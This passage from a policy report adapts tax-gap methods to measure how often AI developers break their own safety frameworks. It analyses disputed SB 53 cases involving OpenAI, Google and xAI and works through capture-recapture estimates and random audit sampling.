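A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model, so users had access to it for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. Swagath (2026), in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*, describes the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This offers some support for Gallagher's inference but doesn't prove that the two were the same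 model.

Google's second answer matters more for the coding. If the additional evaluations covered the dangers in Google's framework and took place before launch, Google may have met its duty to evaluate, whichever model Deep Think was running on. If they were only routine checks for offensive content, it probably didn't. Google hasn't given enough detail for outsiders to tell, so the code is "disputed". An auditor could probably settle the case by reading the test reports and checking their dates. A violation would correspond to nonfiling, because Google would have released a model without the required assessment.

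### The missing risk tiers

OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations. This is the document that counts as its framework under SB 53. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It defines tiers from 1 to 3 for three of them.

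OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 as a preview in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the system cards gave a tier for any of the four risks. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times. OpenAI told Forlini it was confident it had complied. It said the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations.

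The newer framework's wording is looser than Forlini's description of it as a commitment to assign every new model a tier in each category. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting", but it did not explicitly promise to publish a tier for each model. It set no tiers for harmful manipulation and called most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory.

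For cyberattacks, the missing number also makes little practical difference. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under the Preparedness Framework, and the definition of Critical is almost identical to that of the top cyber tier, so a reader can work out the tier.

The lack of reporting on loss of control is harder to explain. OpenAI's older framework has no loss of control category, although it covers AI systems that improve themselves, which is part of the same risk. OpenAI wrote in the newer framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting the remaining risk. If it did this for the three releases, it should have had something to report.

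All three releases are "disputed", partly over the text and partly over the facts. Internal records could show whether OpenAI assessed loss of control. If it didn't, the violations would correspond to nonfiling in the tax gap. If it did but didn't publish the results, the remaining question is whether the framework required publication. The tax gap has no close counterpart to a missed publication duty, so coders should record it as a separate type.

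### What the four cases add up to

| Case | Scope decisions | Type of violation, if there was one | Code | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 1 | Wrongly exempted from a threshold | Not met | Already clear from xAI's documents |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1 | Above a threshold without the promised safeguards | Disputed | A ruling on what the framework means |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 1 | Never assessed | Disputed | Google's test reports and their dates |
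| GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | 3 | Never assessed, or assessed without publication | Disputed | OpenAI's records and a ruling on the duty to publish |

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on any of these cases by early December 2026. In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The Attorney General sued OpenAI in November, but over a different matter, the attack on Hugging Face (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, but its title page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. A judgment in that lawsuit might show how courts treat a broken safety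 policy without deciding any of the four disputes.

The cases cover six scope decisions, of which one is "not met" and five are "disputed". The Midas Project publicised these cases because they looked suspicious, and nobody has counted the unremarkable decisions. The violation rate among these six, which is between 17% and 100% depending on how the disputes are resolved, therefore can't be used as an estimate of how often developers violate their frameworks.

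The known disputes are also unrepresentative in the type of violation they involve. Each came to light because a developer published something that outsiders could compare with its framework, such as a test score or a system card. None involves a developer that tested a model poorly, missed a dangerous ability and reported no problem. Outsiders are least likely to find that kind of violation by reading documents. Its counterpart in tax, underreporting, makes up 77% of the tax gap, though the AI figure could be quite different.

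### An invented industry for the worked examples

Nobody has real figures for a whole industry, so this example uses an invented industry to show how the methods work. Its developers list 100 scope decisions in one year. In 20, the developer declares that the model is above a threshold. In the other 80, the developer decides that the model is below the threshold or that the duty doesn't apply.

The public knows of four violations, all undisputed. Dividing four by 100 gives a naive violation rate of 4%. If one of the four were disputed, the developers' critics and defenders could agree to report a range of 3% to 4%.

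That range would reflect only disagreement about known cases. The naive rate treats the other 96 decisions as compliant, although nobody outside the companies has examined them. If the four known violations are real, the true violation rate for the 100 decisions could be anywhere from 4% to 100%.

Where to look for a violation depends on its type. If a developer accepts that a model has reached a threshold but omits the safeguards, the violation will be among the 20 decisions. If it skips an assessment or wrongly clears a model, the violation will be among the 80, provided the developer listed the decision at all.

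## Listing the models and decisions that should be covered

Auditors can only choose cases from a list, which statisticians call the sampling frame. If they use the developers' list of decisions, any decision the developers left off cannot be selected, however large the sample. In the invented industry, even a flawless audit of all 100 listed decisions would miss any violations in the unlisted ones.

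Checking a developer's list for errors doesn't reveal omissions. Kasmi, Saint-Drenan and colleagues (2026), in *Nationally Consistent, Locally Incomplete*, faced the same problem with French records of rooftop solar panels, because "an installation that was never registered fails no consistency test." They used software to find panels in aerial photographs, corrected for its mistakes, and compared the estimated capacity with the grid operator's records. The national totals agreed to within 3.3%, but in southern Corsica the records contained only 39% of the estimated capacity. An auditor of AI developers should therefore compare lists entry by entry for each developer, since similar totals for the industry could hide one company that omits most of its decisions.

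### What tax records show about independent reporting

People report their income much more accurately when somebody else reports it too. A US employer sends details of each worker's wages to the IRS, which can compare them with the worker's tax return. According to GAO, taxpayers misreport about 1% of income when third parties report it in full, and about 55% when there is little or no such reporting, as with the earnings of sole proprietors. GAO says the IRS believes these reports change behaviour because taxpayers know the IRS receives them.

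Third-party reporting doesn't explain the whole difference. Johnson points out that employers also withhold tax from wages, which leaves workers with less to gain by hiding them. The IRS puts misreporting at 6% for income that third parties report without withholding tax, which is still far below 55%. But people who run their own businesses also have more complicated accounts and more room for honest mistakes. The figures are good evidence that independent records help, but they can't be used to predict how much more complete an AI developer's list would become.

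### How tax authorities look for people who never file

When someone doesn't file a tax return, the IRS has no return to check, so it looks for nonfilers in other records. *Agencywide Coordination Could Enhance the IRS's Approach to Nonfilers* (2026), a report from TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, describes a computer program that picks out people who filed one year but not the next, and people whose wage forms or similar documents suggest that they should have filed. The program identified 14.7 million potential nonfilers for 2022.

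These are only leads. The IRS sent notices in 4,918 cases where the taxpayer had already filed, and GAO found in 2010 that many businesses the IRS investigated for not filing weren't required to file.

In *Ghosts in the Income Tax Machinery*, Erard, Langetieg and colleagues (2020) show how to turn such leads into an estimate. They started with everyone who appeared on a third-party form but not on a tax return, added estimated self-employment income, which third parties seldom report, and worked out who earned enough to be legally required to file. They concluded that 10–12% of people required to file fail to do so on time in any given year, and that 6.5–8% never file. An AI auditor would likewise need to find the unlisted models and then check which duties could apply to them.

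Some people appear on neither a tax return nor a third-party form. The IRS acknowledges this gap in *Estimating the Extent of Individual Income Tax Filing Noncompliance*, a presentation that compares its records with the census. The IRS has two methods for estimating nonfiling, one of which adds census data, and its *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) reports that they have consistently given similar results. But both methods take people's income from the same third-party forms, so their agreement is weak evidence about income that nobody reports.

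AI auditors already know who the large developers are, so they need to find those developers' missing models and decisions. The IRS, by contrast, has no reliable estimate for companies that never file.

### What a third-party report would be for AI

A wage form is useful because the employer keeps payroll records and reports on all its workers, not just those who look suspicious. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a report from a cloud company that rents computing power to developers. It could list every training run above a certain size, with the customer, the dates and the amount of computing used. The cloud company wouldn't need to know what each model could do. The auditor would then ask the developer which model came out of each run and whether it had decided that the model was covered.

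Such reports would have gaps. A developer that trains models in its own data centres would be reporting on itself. Records of chip sales would show how much computing it could do but not what it did. Fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model, often takes too little computing to reach any practical reporting threshold.

Current laws rely mainly on developers to identify themselves and their models. Under the EU's AI Act, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the criteria for systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 52*). The Commission must also publish a list of these models (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 52*). The Act provides for cases where the Commission learns of an unreported model, but the definition quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

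Kwon and Casper (2026) found in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that California's SB 53 has no register of developers. The version of New York's law they examined required developers to register but not to list their internal systems. Kwon and Casper believe the EU rules probably cover some internal use.

### Building an outside list

Without third-party reports, an auditor can combine several less complete sources.

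| Source | What an auditor can find there | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Release notes | Announced models and updates, with dates | Unannounced updates and internal models |
| API model names | Versions that customers can use | Changes made under the same name |
| Public model databases | Well-documented models from many developers | Minor versions and undocumented models |
| Benchmark entries | Models that someone has tested, sometimes under a code name | Models that nobody has tested publicly |
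| Cloud and chip records | Large training runs and heavy use | Small updates and work in developers' own data centres |
| Staff reports | Internal models and skipped assessments | Anything staff don't know about or are afraid to report |

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that providers may modify the models they offer through an API, the interface that customers' software uses. They may do this to block a new jailbreak, for example, even though model names often include a date, which suggests that the model stays the same. The researchers tracked the probabilities that models assigned to possible next words and could detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning. However, only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many models, returned these probabilities on request.

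Other tests compare only a model's answers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work that found software-only tests unreliable when a provider substitutes a subtly different model. Even a successful test shows only that something changed, so the auditor still has to find out whether the change was large enough to require a decision under the developer's framework.

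The research organisation Epoch AI maintains a database of over 3,500 models, which it describes as non-exhaustive. Epoch AI aims to include most models that were state of the art at release, widely cited or widely used. According to its *Inclusion*, there must also be reliable documentation that a model exists. This rule is sensible for a public database, but it excludes models that developers have kept secret.

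Most of these sources list models and updates, but the compliance gap is measured in scope decisions, so the auditor needs a rule for converting models and updates into decisions. For each model, update or internal use, the auditor could list every framework duty that might apply and count each as one decision. If the developer never considered a duty, the auditor would record a decision that the duty didn't apply. The developer's list and the outside list both have to follow this rule. Otherwise the developer might enter a model once while the outside list had separate entries for three updates, and nobody could say how many entries matched.

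Models used only inside the company are the hardest to find. Kwon and Casper observe that a public release leads to user reports, outside research and press coverage, while internal use produces none of these. Developers often internally use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may adjust internal systems continuously without naming each version. An auditor who knows about the public version of a model may therefore not know that a less restricted one exists.

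*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development." Outsiders know this because Anthropic chose to publish it. The summaries of internal risk assessments that SB 53 requires won't reveal a model that the developer never assessed.

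Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose how their internal models relate to public ones, and what share of the computing used to run models inside the company goes to the internal models. An auditor could compare those figures with cloud bills. If the listed models accounted for much less computing than the developer had paid for, there might be an unlisted model, although the bills wouldn't identify it. For now, staff are probably the best source on internal models. SB 53 protects some staff from retaliation, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in the version of New York's law they examined.

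### Estimating the decisions on neither list

Even a good outside list will be incomplete. Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how much is missing from them. Ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, the marked animals probably make up about a fifth of the population.

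In the invented industry, the developers list 100 decisions. An auditor compiles an outside list of 60, and 50 decisions are on both lists. The calculation then has three steps:

1. The developers declared 50 of the 60 decisions on the outside list, or 83%.
2. Assume that they also declared 83% of all decisions, including those that the auditor didn't find.
3. The 100 declared decisions are then 83% of the total, so the total is 100 ÷ (50/60) = 120.

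In general, if the lists contain *A* and *B* entries and *M* entries are on both, the estimated total is:

*N* = *A* × *B* / *M* = 100 × 60 / 50 = 120

| | On the outside list | Not on the outside list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developers' list | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Not on the developers' list | 10 | 10 (estimated) | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 120 |

Developers therefore failed to declare an estimated 20 decisions. The auditor can name ten of them and add them to the sampling frame, which grows to 110. The other ten are on neither list, so the auditor can estimate how many there are but can't examine them.

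The overlap also depends partly on chance. The usual formula for the standard error, √(100 × 60 × 50 × 10 / 50³), gives about 4.9, so a rough 95% range for the total is 110 to 130. That range reflects only chance variation, and it holds only if the method suits the data.

The larger total lowers the rate of known violations from 4% (four of 100 decisions) to 3.3% (four of 120). The lower rate is misleading because nobody has examined the 20 undeclared decisions, and developers may have had a reason to leave them out.

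### When the estimate is too high or too low

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out four conditions for the method. The population must not change between the two counts, the researchers must match entries correctly, the lists must be independent, and every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list.

An auditor can meet the stable-population condition by making both lists cover the same period. Kasmi and colleagues did this by ignoring solar panels connected after the date of the local photograph. Otherwise, new panels would have looked like errors in the records.

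Matching is harder, because a developer's internal code name for a model may differ from its public name. If the auditor overlooked five of the 50 matches, the estimate would rise to 100 × 60 / 45, or about 133. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, warns of the same error when enumerators count a child twice without realising it. An auditor should ask developers for all the names they use for each model and check unmatched entries by hand before treating them as undeclared.

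The lists are not independent if the auditor mainly finds decisions that developers are also likely to declare. In an extreme case, the auditor might take all 60 entries from announcements of decisions that the developers had also listed. The overlap would be 60 and the estimate 100, which would wrongly suggest that nothing was missing. *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey* describes a milder version of this problem in disease reporting. Doctors are more likely to report severe cases, and a laboratory diagnosis may also make a report more likely, so the two lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low.

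Staff reports can instead make the estimate too high, because whistleblowers tend to report what their employer has hidden. Suppose they reveal five of the ten decisions that were on neither list. If the auditor adds these to the outside list, it grows to 65 while the overlap stays at 50, and the estimate rises to 130 even though the true total is still 120. The auditor should add the five decisions to the sampling frame but leave them out of the capture-recapture calculation.

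Unequal chances of appearing on the lists can make the estimate too high or too low. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) gives the example of one list that mainly covers people in one region and another that mainly covers people elsewhere. Few people then appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too high. The same could happen with AI models if cloud records mostly covered small companies that rent computing power, while the developers' list mostly came from large companies with their own data centres.

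Secret internal models are a more serious problem. Suppose the invented industry has another 40 decisions about such models, and none appears on either list. The auditor still has lists of 100 and 60 with an overlap of 50, so the estimate is still 120, which implies that developers failed to declare 20 decisions. The true total is 160, so they actually failed to declare 60. *Estimation of the burden of out-of-hospital traumatic cardiac arrest in Karachi, Pakistan* had a similar limitation. Some patients never reached a hospital, and most ambulance patients went to the same hospitals that supplied the other list. The study concluded that it might have underestimated the number of cases.

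Auditors can partly address this problem by making separate estimates for public releases, minor updates and internal use. Cases within each group are more alike, so the assumption of equal chances is easier to defend. Separate estimates also show where the data are weakest. If the outside list contains no internal uses, the overlap for that group is zero and the formula requires dividing by zero. The auditor should then report that there is no estimate for internal use, rather than assume that developers declare internal models as often as public ones.

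### What a third list adds

An auditor can't test whether two lists are independent without a third source, as *Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* notes.

Suppose the auditor obtains cloud records that cover 72 decisions in the invented industry. The auditor's outside list contains 36 of them, and the developers declared 30 of those. They also declared 30 of the 36 that are not on the outside list. The rate is 83% in both groups, so there is no sign that the outside list favours decisions that developers declare. Six of the 72 decisions are new to the auditor. With those included, an estimated four decisions remain on none of the three lists, and the total is still 120.

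If the cloud records contained 12 new decisions instead of six, the developers would have declared 83% of the decisions that were also on the outside list, but only 71% (30 out of 42) of those that weren't. This would suggest that the original two lists overlapped too much and that 120 was too low.

To correct the estimate, the auditor can assume that the two lists are related in the same way among decisions missing from the cloud records. The standard formula multiplies the number of decisions on all three lists by the numbers found on only one list, then divides by the numbers found on exactly two:

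(30 × 20 × 4 × 12) / (20 × 30 × 6) = 8

The auditor has now identified 122 decisions and estimates that eight more are on no list, for a total of 130.

The correction still relies on an assumption that the data can't test, though a weaker one. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that models can fit the same lists equally well and give arbitrarily different totals. They argue that researchers who can't justify their assumption for the case at hand should publish no estimate. Adding lists doesn't remove the difficulty, and *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) notes that the usual assumption becomes harder to interpret with more than three.

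A third list also adds little if it repeats the others. Release notes, model databases and benchmark sites all depend heavily on what developers announce, so an auditor should probably merge them into one list. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* similarly combined related administrative records on whooping cough into one source, and chose a formula that gives a lower bound. Cloud records would be a better third list because cloud providers create them for billing, whether or not the developer announces a model.

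Even three independent lists would omit a model that a developer trained in its own data centre, never announced and used only internally. The estimate of 120 decisions in the invented industry therefore covers only models and uses that outsiders had some chance of finding.

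## Drawing a random audit sample

Once auditors have a list of scope decisions, they can examine the ones that look suspicious, which is a targeted audit, or draw a random sample in which every decision on the list has a known probability of selection. A targeted audit usually finds more violations for the same effort, but auditors need a random sample to estimate how common violations are across the whole list.

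### Finding violations and measuring them

If exactly one of 100 decisions is a violation, an auditor who checks them in random order needs 50.5 audits on average to find it. If good information shows an 80% chance that the violation is among 20 suspicious decisions, checking those 20 first cuts the average to 20.5. Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, prove that checking items from most to least suspicious is the fastest search when inspectors can choose the order. They assume that inspectors know how suspicious each item should be, which they admit is often untrue in practice.

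Auditors can't project the results of such a search to the rest of the list. If they examine ten suspicious decisions out of 100 and six are violations, the 60% rate describes only those ten. The rate among the other 90 is probably lower, but auditors can't tell from these results how much lower.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, measured this trade-off with US tax data. They took returns from 2006 to 2014 that the IRS had audited at random and treated them as the whole population, so they knew the true average. They used several methods to choose 600 returns a year and compared how much unpaid tax each method found and how accurately it estimated the average unpaid tax per return.

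| How the method chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Audits that found almost nothing | Average error of the estimate | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted risk | $43.6 million | 36.5% | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Mostly highest risk, about a tenth at random | $41.3 million | 38.3% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| By chance, with better odds for riskier returns | $40.5 million | 38.3% | 0.6% | 24.5% |
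| Entirely at random | $12.7 million | 53.1% | 1.5% | 14.7% |

Choosing audits by risk found more than three times as much unpaid tax as choosing them at random. But the resulting estimate of average unpaid tax was wrong by about 16%, even after a statistical correction for the selection. The risk-based estimates also varied less between runs than those from random audits, so an analyst who saw only their consistency would have trusted them too much. The errors in the random-audit estimates largely cancelled out over many runs, and statisticians can calculate the likely size of the error from a single random sample.

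More than half of the random audits in the simulation found almost nothing, and Henderson and colleagues note that critics object to the burden such audits put on honest taxpayers. The objection is weaker for AI developers, which are mostly large companies and could cite a clean random audit as more convincing evidence of good conduct than documents they had chosen themselves.

### The US National Research Program

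The IRS has measured compliance through random audits since tax year 2001, as part of its National Research Program. It keeps these audits separate from its ordinary ones, which target returns likely to yield more tax. The IRS uses the random audit results to estimate how much individuals underreport, and to train one of the scoring systems it uses to choose returns for ordinary audits.

The programme uses a stratified sample. The IRS sorts returns into groups (strata) by characteristics such as reported income, self-employment and claims for certain tax credits, then draws at random within each group. This lets the IRS sample small but important groups more heavily. In the 105,167 random audits from 2006 to 2013 that Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2023) analysed in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, 11% of the taxpayers were in the top 1% by reported income. Each of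 these taxpayers therefore gets a smaller weight when analysts calculate national figures. Random selection didn't make the auditors better at recognising evasion, and Guyton and colleagues found that the auditors missed most sophisticated evasion.

The sample has shrunk considerably. According to GAO, it contained about 45,000 returns for 2001 and between 12,500 and 14,200 for most years from 2006 to 2015, when the IRS combined three years of audits for each estimate. Since 2017 it has usually contained about 4,000, a reduction the IRS attributes to declining resources. All else being equal, cutting a sample from 45,000 to 4,000 makes the margin of error about 3.4 times as wide. Estimates for small groups lose the most precision. The programme used to cover more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, but the new samples have included fewer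 than 500 a year.

The IRS hopes to make up for some of this with machine learning. Its models estimate each return's risk of noncompliance and the likely change in tax. For tax year 2021, the IRS drew 1,500 returns at random from groups based partly on how much each return could improve the models, so every return had some chance of selection. It chose another 2,500 from returns that were likely to produce a large tax change. Only the first sample can represent all taxpayers in the traditional way. In *Classification of NRP Returns* (2023), a chapter of its staff manual, the IRS changed its description of how it selects returns from "randomly" to "statistically".

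For tax year 2019, the IRS drew 4,000 returns by the old method and 4,000 by the new one, which is a good way to test a new design, but it dropped the old method before the results were complete. GAO also found that the IRS's documentation was too incomplete for an analyst to run the selection models. An AI auditor should avoid both mistakes, especially the second, because nobody can calculate the right weights later without a record of each case's chance of selection.

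The programme's results also arrive late. The IRS published its estimate for 2014–2016 in October 2022, six years after the last tax year it covered. The next update is overdue, and Johnson reports that the head of the IRS, Frank Bisignano, has questioned before Congress whether the tax gap estimates are useful.

With a six-year delay, an AI auditor would now be publishing figures for 2020, when no developer had a safety framework. The delay would probably be much shorter for a few dozen audits than for thousands, but the auditor should still commit to a publication date before seeing the results. Otherwise, an official who dislikes the figures could postpone them.

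### The Danish experiment

In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) worked with Denmark's tax authority on a stratified random sample of 42,784 people. The sample included 25,020 self-employed people, far more than their share of taxpayers, because they have more opportunity to underreport. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of the sample and deliberately did not audit the other half.

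The audits found that people left only about 2% of their income unreported overall. The share was well below 1% for income that employers, banks and others had also reported to the authority, but around 40% for income that no one else had reported. The overall figure alone would have hidden this difference, so an AI auditor should likewise publish separate results for different kinds of decision.

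The following year, the authority wrote to randomly chosen employees from both halves, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of an audit. Those who received a letter were more likely to correct their returns in the authority's favour. Employees who had been audited the year before also reported more income than those who hadn't. In both cases, the change came from income that third parties didn't report.

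These effects help a tax authority raise revenue, but they complicate measurement. A developer that knows which decisions auditors will examine can take extra care with them, and the audit will then overstate how well the developer handles the rest.

An AI auditor probably couldn't repeat the Danish experiment, which needed thousands of people deciding separately, because a few companies make nearly all the important scope decisions. If auditors examined half of a company's decisions, the same staff would probably handle the other half more carefully too, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

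### Designing the sample for AI developers

Auditors should sample scope decisions, because the compliance gap is a share of decisions. Sampling models would be simpler, but models can differ in how many decisions they involve. If it is more practical to choose a model and examine all its decisions, auditors should treat those decisions as a cluster, because mistakes about the same model are likely to be related.

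The most useful way to divide the list is by whether the developer declared the model above a capability threshold, because different types of violation occur in the two groups. Decisions that developers left off their own list should form a third group. In the invented industry, the auditor found ten of these, few enough to audit them all.

The auditor should also spread the sample across developers, but making each developer a separate stratum can divide it too finely. With twelve developers and two kinds of decision, there would be 24 groups, and 40 audits would average fewer than two per group. The usual formula for the margin of error requires at least two in each. A simpler method is to sort the decisions of each kind by developer and select them at regular intervals from a random starting point. With an interval of two, a developer with six decisions of one kind would have exactly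 three audited.

Auditors can examine some groups of decisions more heavily than others if they weight each audited decision by one divided by its probability of selection. A decision with a one-in-two chance of selection then represents two decisions, itself and one that nobody examined. The audited decisions can't represent a decision that had no chance of selection, so developers must not be able to exempt decisions from the draw, for example by calling them commercially sensitive.

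The sample must be drawn in a way that gives no reason to suspect manipulation. TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) examined how the IRS had reduced the size of some of its random samples. A computer makes such a selection from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same selection. The IRS had not chosen its seeds independently and documented them beforehand, so somebody could have tried different seeds until particular taxpayers stayed in the sample. TIGTA found no misconduct, but the IRS couldn't rule it out from its own records.

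An AI auditor could prevent this in four steps:

1. Fix the list of decisions and the sampling rates, and lodge a copy with a third party.
2. Choose a secret number and lodge that too.
3. Wait for a public random event, such as a national lottery draw, and combine its result with the secret number to make the seed.
4. Draw the sample once, and publish the secret number after the audits are finished.

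The auditor can't steer the result because the lottery comes later, and developers can't predict it because they don't know the secret number. Developers should know that random audits take place and roughly how likely they are, but the auditor should tell them which decisions it has chosen only after they have made those decisions and can no longer alter the records. A past audit shouldn't exempt a developer from the next draw, because the developer could then relax after each audit.

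After the draw, the auditor must not replace a difficult case with an easier one. If the records for a chosen decision are missing, the auditor keeps the decision in the sample and codes it "disputed".

A regulator can also follow up tips and suspicious cases and still estimate the total number of violations. It can audit every suspicious decision and draw a random sample from the rest. In the invented industry, the auditor might examine the ten most suspicious decisions and find six violations, then examine a random 30 of the other 90 and find four. The first six violations count once each because all the suspicious decisions were audited. Each decision in the random sample represents three of the 90, so the other four violations count as 12. The estimate is therefore 6 + 12 = 18 violations in 100 decisions, or 18%. Pooling all 40 audits without weights would give 10 out of 40, or 25%, which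 is too high because it overrepresents the suspicious cases.

The random part has to be large enough to support an estimate by itself. In the simulation by Henderson and colleagues, choosing about a tenth of the audits at random cost only 5% of the revenue. But estimates of the average from that tenth alone varied by 37% between runs, compared with 15% when every audit was random. A regulator that chose four of its 40 audits at random could say very little about the industry.

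### Estimating the violation rate

The main worked example uses the simpler design, in which the auditor ignores suspicion and samples both groups of the invented industry at random. The auditor examines 10 of the 20 decisions declared above a threshold and finds one violation. It examines 30 of the other 80 and finds six violations.

| Group | Decisions | Audited | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
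|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared above a threshold | 20 | 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Declared below, or duty said not to apply | 80 | 30 | 6 | 2.67 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 7 | | 18 |

The estimate is 18 violations in 100 decisions, compared with the four the public knew about. Most of the difference comes from the second group, where developers had said they had no obligations.

A different sample of 40 would have given a somewhat different answer. To work out how different, the auditor calculates the variance of each group's estimate and adds them together. For a group of *N* decisions of which the auditor examined *n* and found a share *p* to be violations, the variance is:

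*N*² × (1 − *n*/*N*) × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*n* − 1)

For the two groups, this gives:

20² × (1 − 10/20) × 0.1 × 0.9 / 9 = 2.0

80² × (1 − 30/80) × 0.2 × 0.8 / 29 = 22.1

The total is 24.1, and the standard error is its square root, 4.9. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from 8 to 28 violations.

The term (1 − *n*/*N*) corrects for the small population. The auditor has examined a large part of the list, so only the rest is uncertain. If the auditor examined every decision, the term and the sampling error would both be zero. Without the correction, the interval would be 6 to 30. National opinion polls can ignore it because they interview a tiny fraction of the population, but an AI auditor who did so would overstate the uncertainty.

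The interval is approximate because it relies on a bell-shaped curve, which fits poorly when a group contains a single violation. For a published figure, the auditor should use an exact method based on the number of possible samples. The interval also covers only sampling error. It doesn't account for violations that the auditors examined but failed to recognise, or for decisions that developers didn't list.

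Disputed cases add a separate uncertainty. If two of the six violations in the second group were disputed, the estimate would be about 18 if both were counted as violations and about 13 if neither was. Each disputed case in that group changes the total by 2.67, so a disagreement over one ambiguous sentence in a framework can noticeably affect the estimate.

The auditor would get the most precise total by putting more of the 40 audits where there are more decisions and where outcomes vary more, which here means about 6 in the first group and 34 in the second. But this split would reduce the standard error only from 4.9 to 4.8. It seems worth giving up that much precision to examine more of the decisions about models that developers consider dangerous.

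### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor instead examines 20 of the 100 decisions at random and finds no violations. A random sample of 20 would include none of the four publicly known violations about 40% of the time, but the developers might still announce that an independent audit had found full compliance.

To find out how many violations a clean sample leaves possible, the auditor asks how likely that result would be for each possible number. If there were *D* violations among the 100 decisions, the probability that a sample of 20 contained none of them would be:

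(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × ... , with *D* terms

The probability of a clean sample is 5.7% with 12 violations and 4.4% with 13. The usual standard rejects any number of violations that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, so the auditor can rule out 13 or more violations but not 12. The auditor can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the violation rate is no higher than 12%.

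| Clean audits out of 100 decisions | Violations still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24 |
| 20 | 12 |
| 40 | 5 |
| 80 | 1 |

A clean sample is still valuable, because 20 audits that find no violations lower the maximum number of violations from 100 to 12. But ruling out the last few takes many more audits. If a single violation could be catastrophic, the regulator would do better to examine every high-stakes decision, because a random sample small enough to be practical can't show that there are no violations.

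The calculation also depends on selecting the 20 decisions at random. If the developers had chosen them, all of the other 80 could contain violations even if the audit found none.

### When there are only a few developers

The worked example draws decisions from the whole industry. An auditor might prefer to visit only some of the developers, because after spending time learning how a company keeps its records, the auditor can do each further audit there more cheaply. But this produces less information, since decisions at one company tend to resemble each other. The same people interpret the same framework, and if they misread a clause once, they will probably misread it again.

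Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation that runs from 0, if decisions at the same developer are no more alike than others, to 1, if they are all the same. With *m* audits at each developer and a correlation of *r*, the variance is larger than for independent audits by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

With five audits at each of eight developers and a correlation of 0.3 between results at the same developer, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The 40 audits then provide about as much information as 40 / 2.2 ≈ 18 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 50% wider than it would be with 40 independent audits. The 0.3 is an assumption, because nobody has measured this correlation for AI developers.

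| Developers visited | Audits at each | Equivalent number of independent audits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 11 |
| 8 | 5 | 18 |
| 20 | 2 | 31 |

Each additional audit at the same developers adds less information. With eight developers and a correlation of 0.3 between results at the same developer, even an unlimited number of audits would be worth no more than about 27 independent ones (8 / 0.3). The remaining uncertainty comes from the developers that were not audited.

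The best solution is to include every developer, which is realistic because METR found only twelve with published frameworks. Differences between companies then don't add to the sampling error, because the sample includes all of them. But the result describes only those companies in that year. It would be weak evidence about a new developer, because the auditor would be generalising from about a dozen companies, however many decisions it had examined.

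Results for individual developers would also be imprecise. A company that makes ten decisions in a year and passes random audits of four could still have violations in four of the other six, by the same 95% standard. An auditor could combine several years, as the IRS did from 2006, but the resulting average might conceal a recent change. Until it has more data, the auditor should publish a rate for the industry and avoid ranking companies by their audit results.

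### Auditing every decision instead

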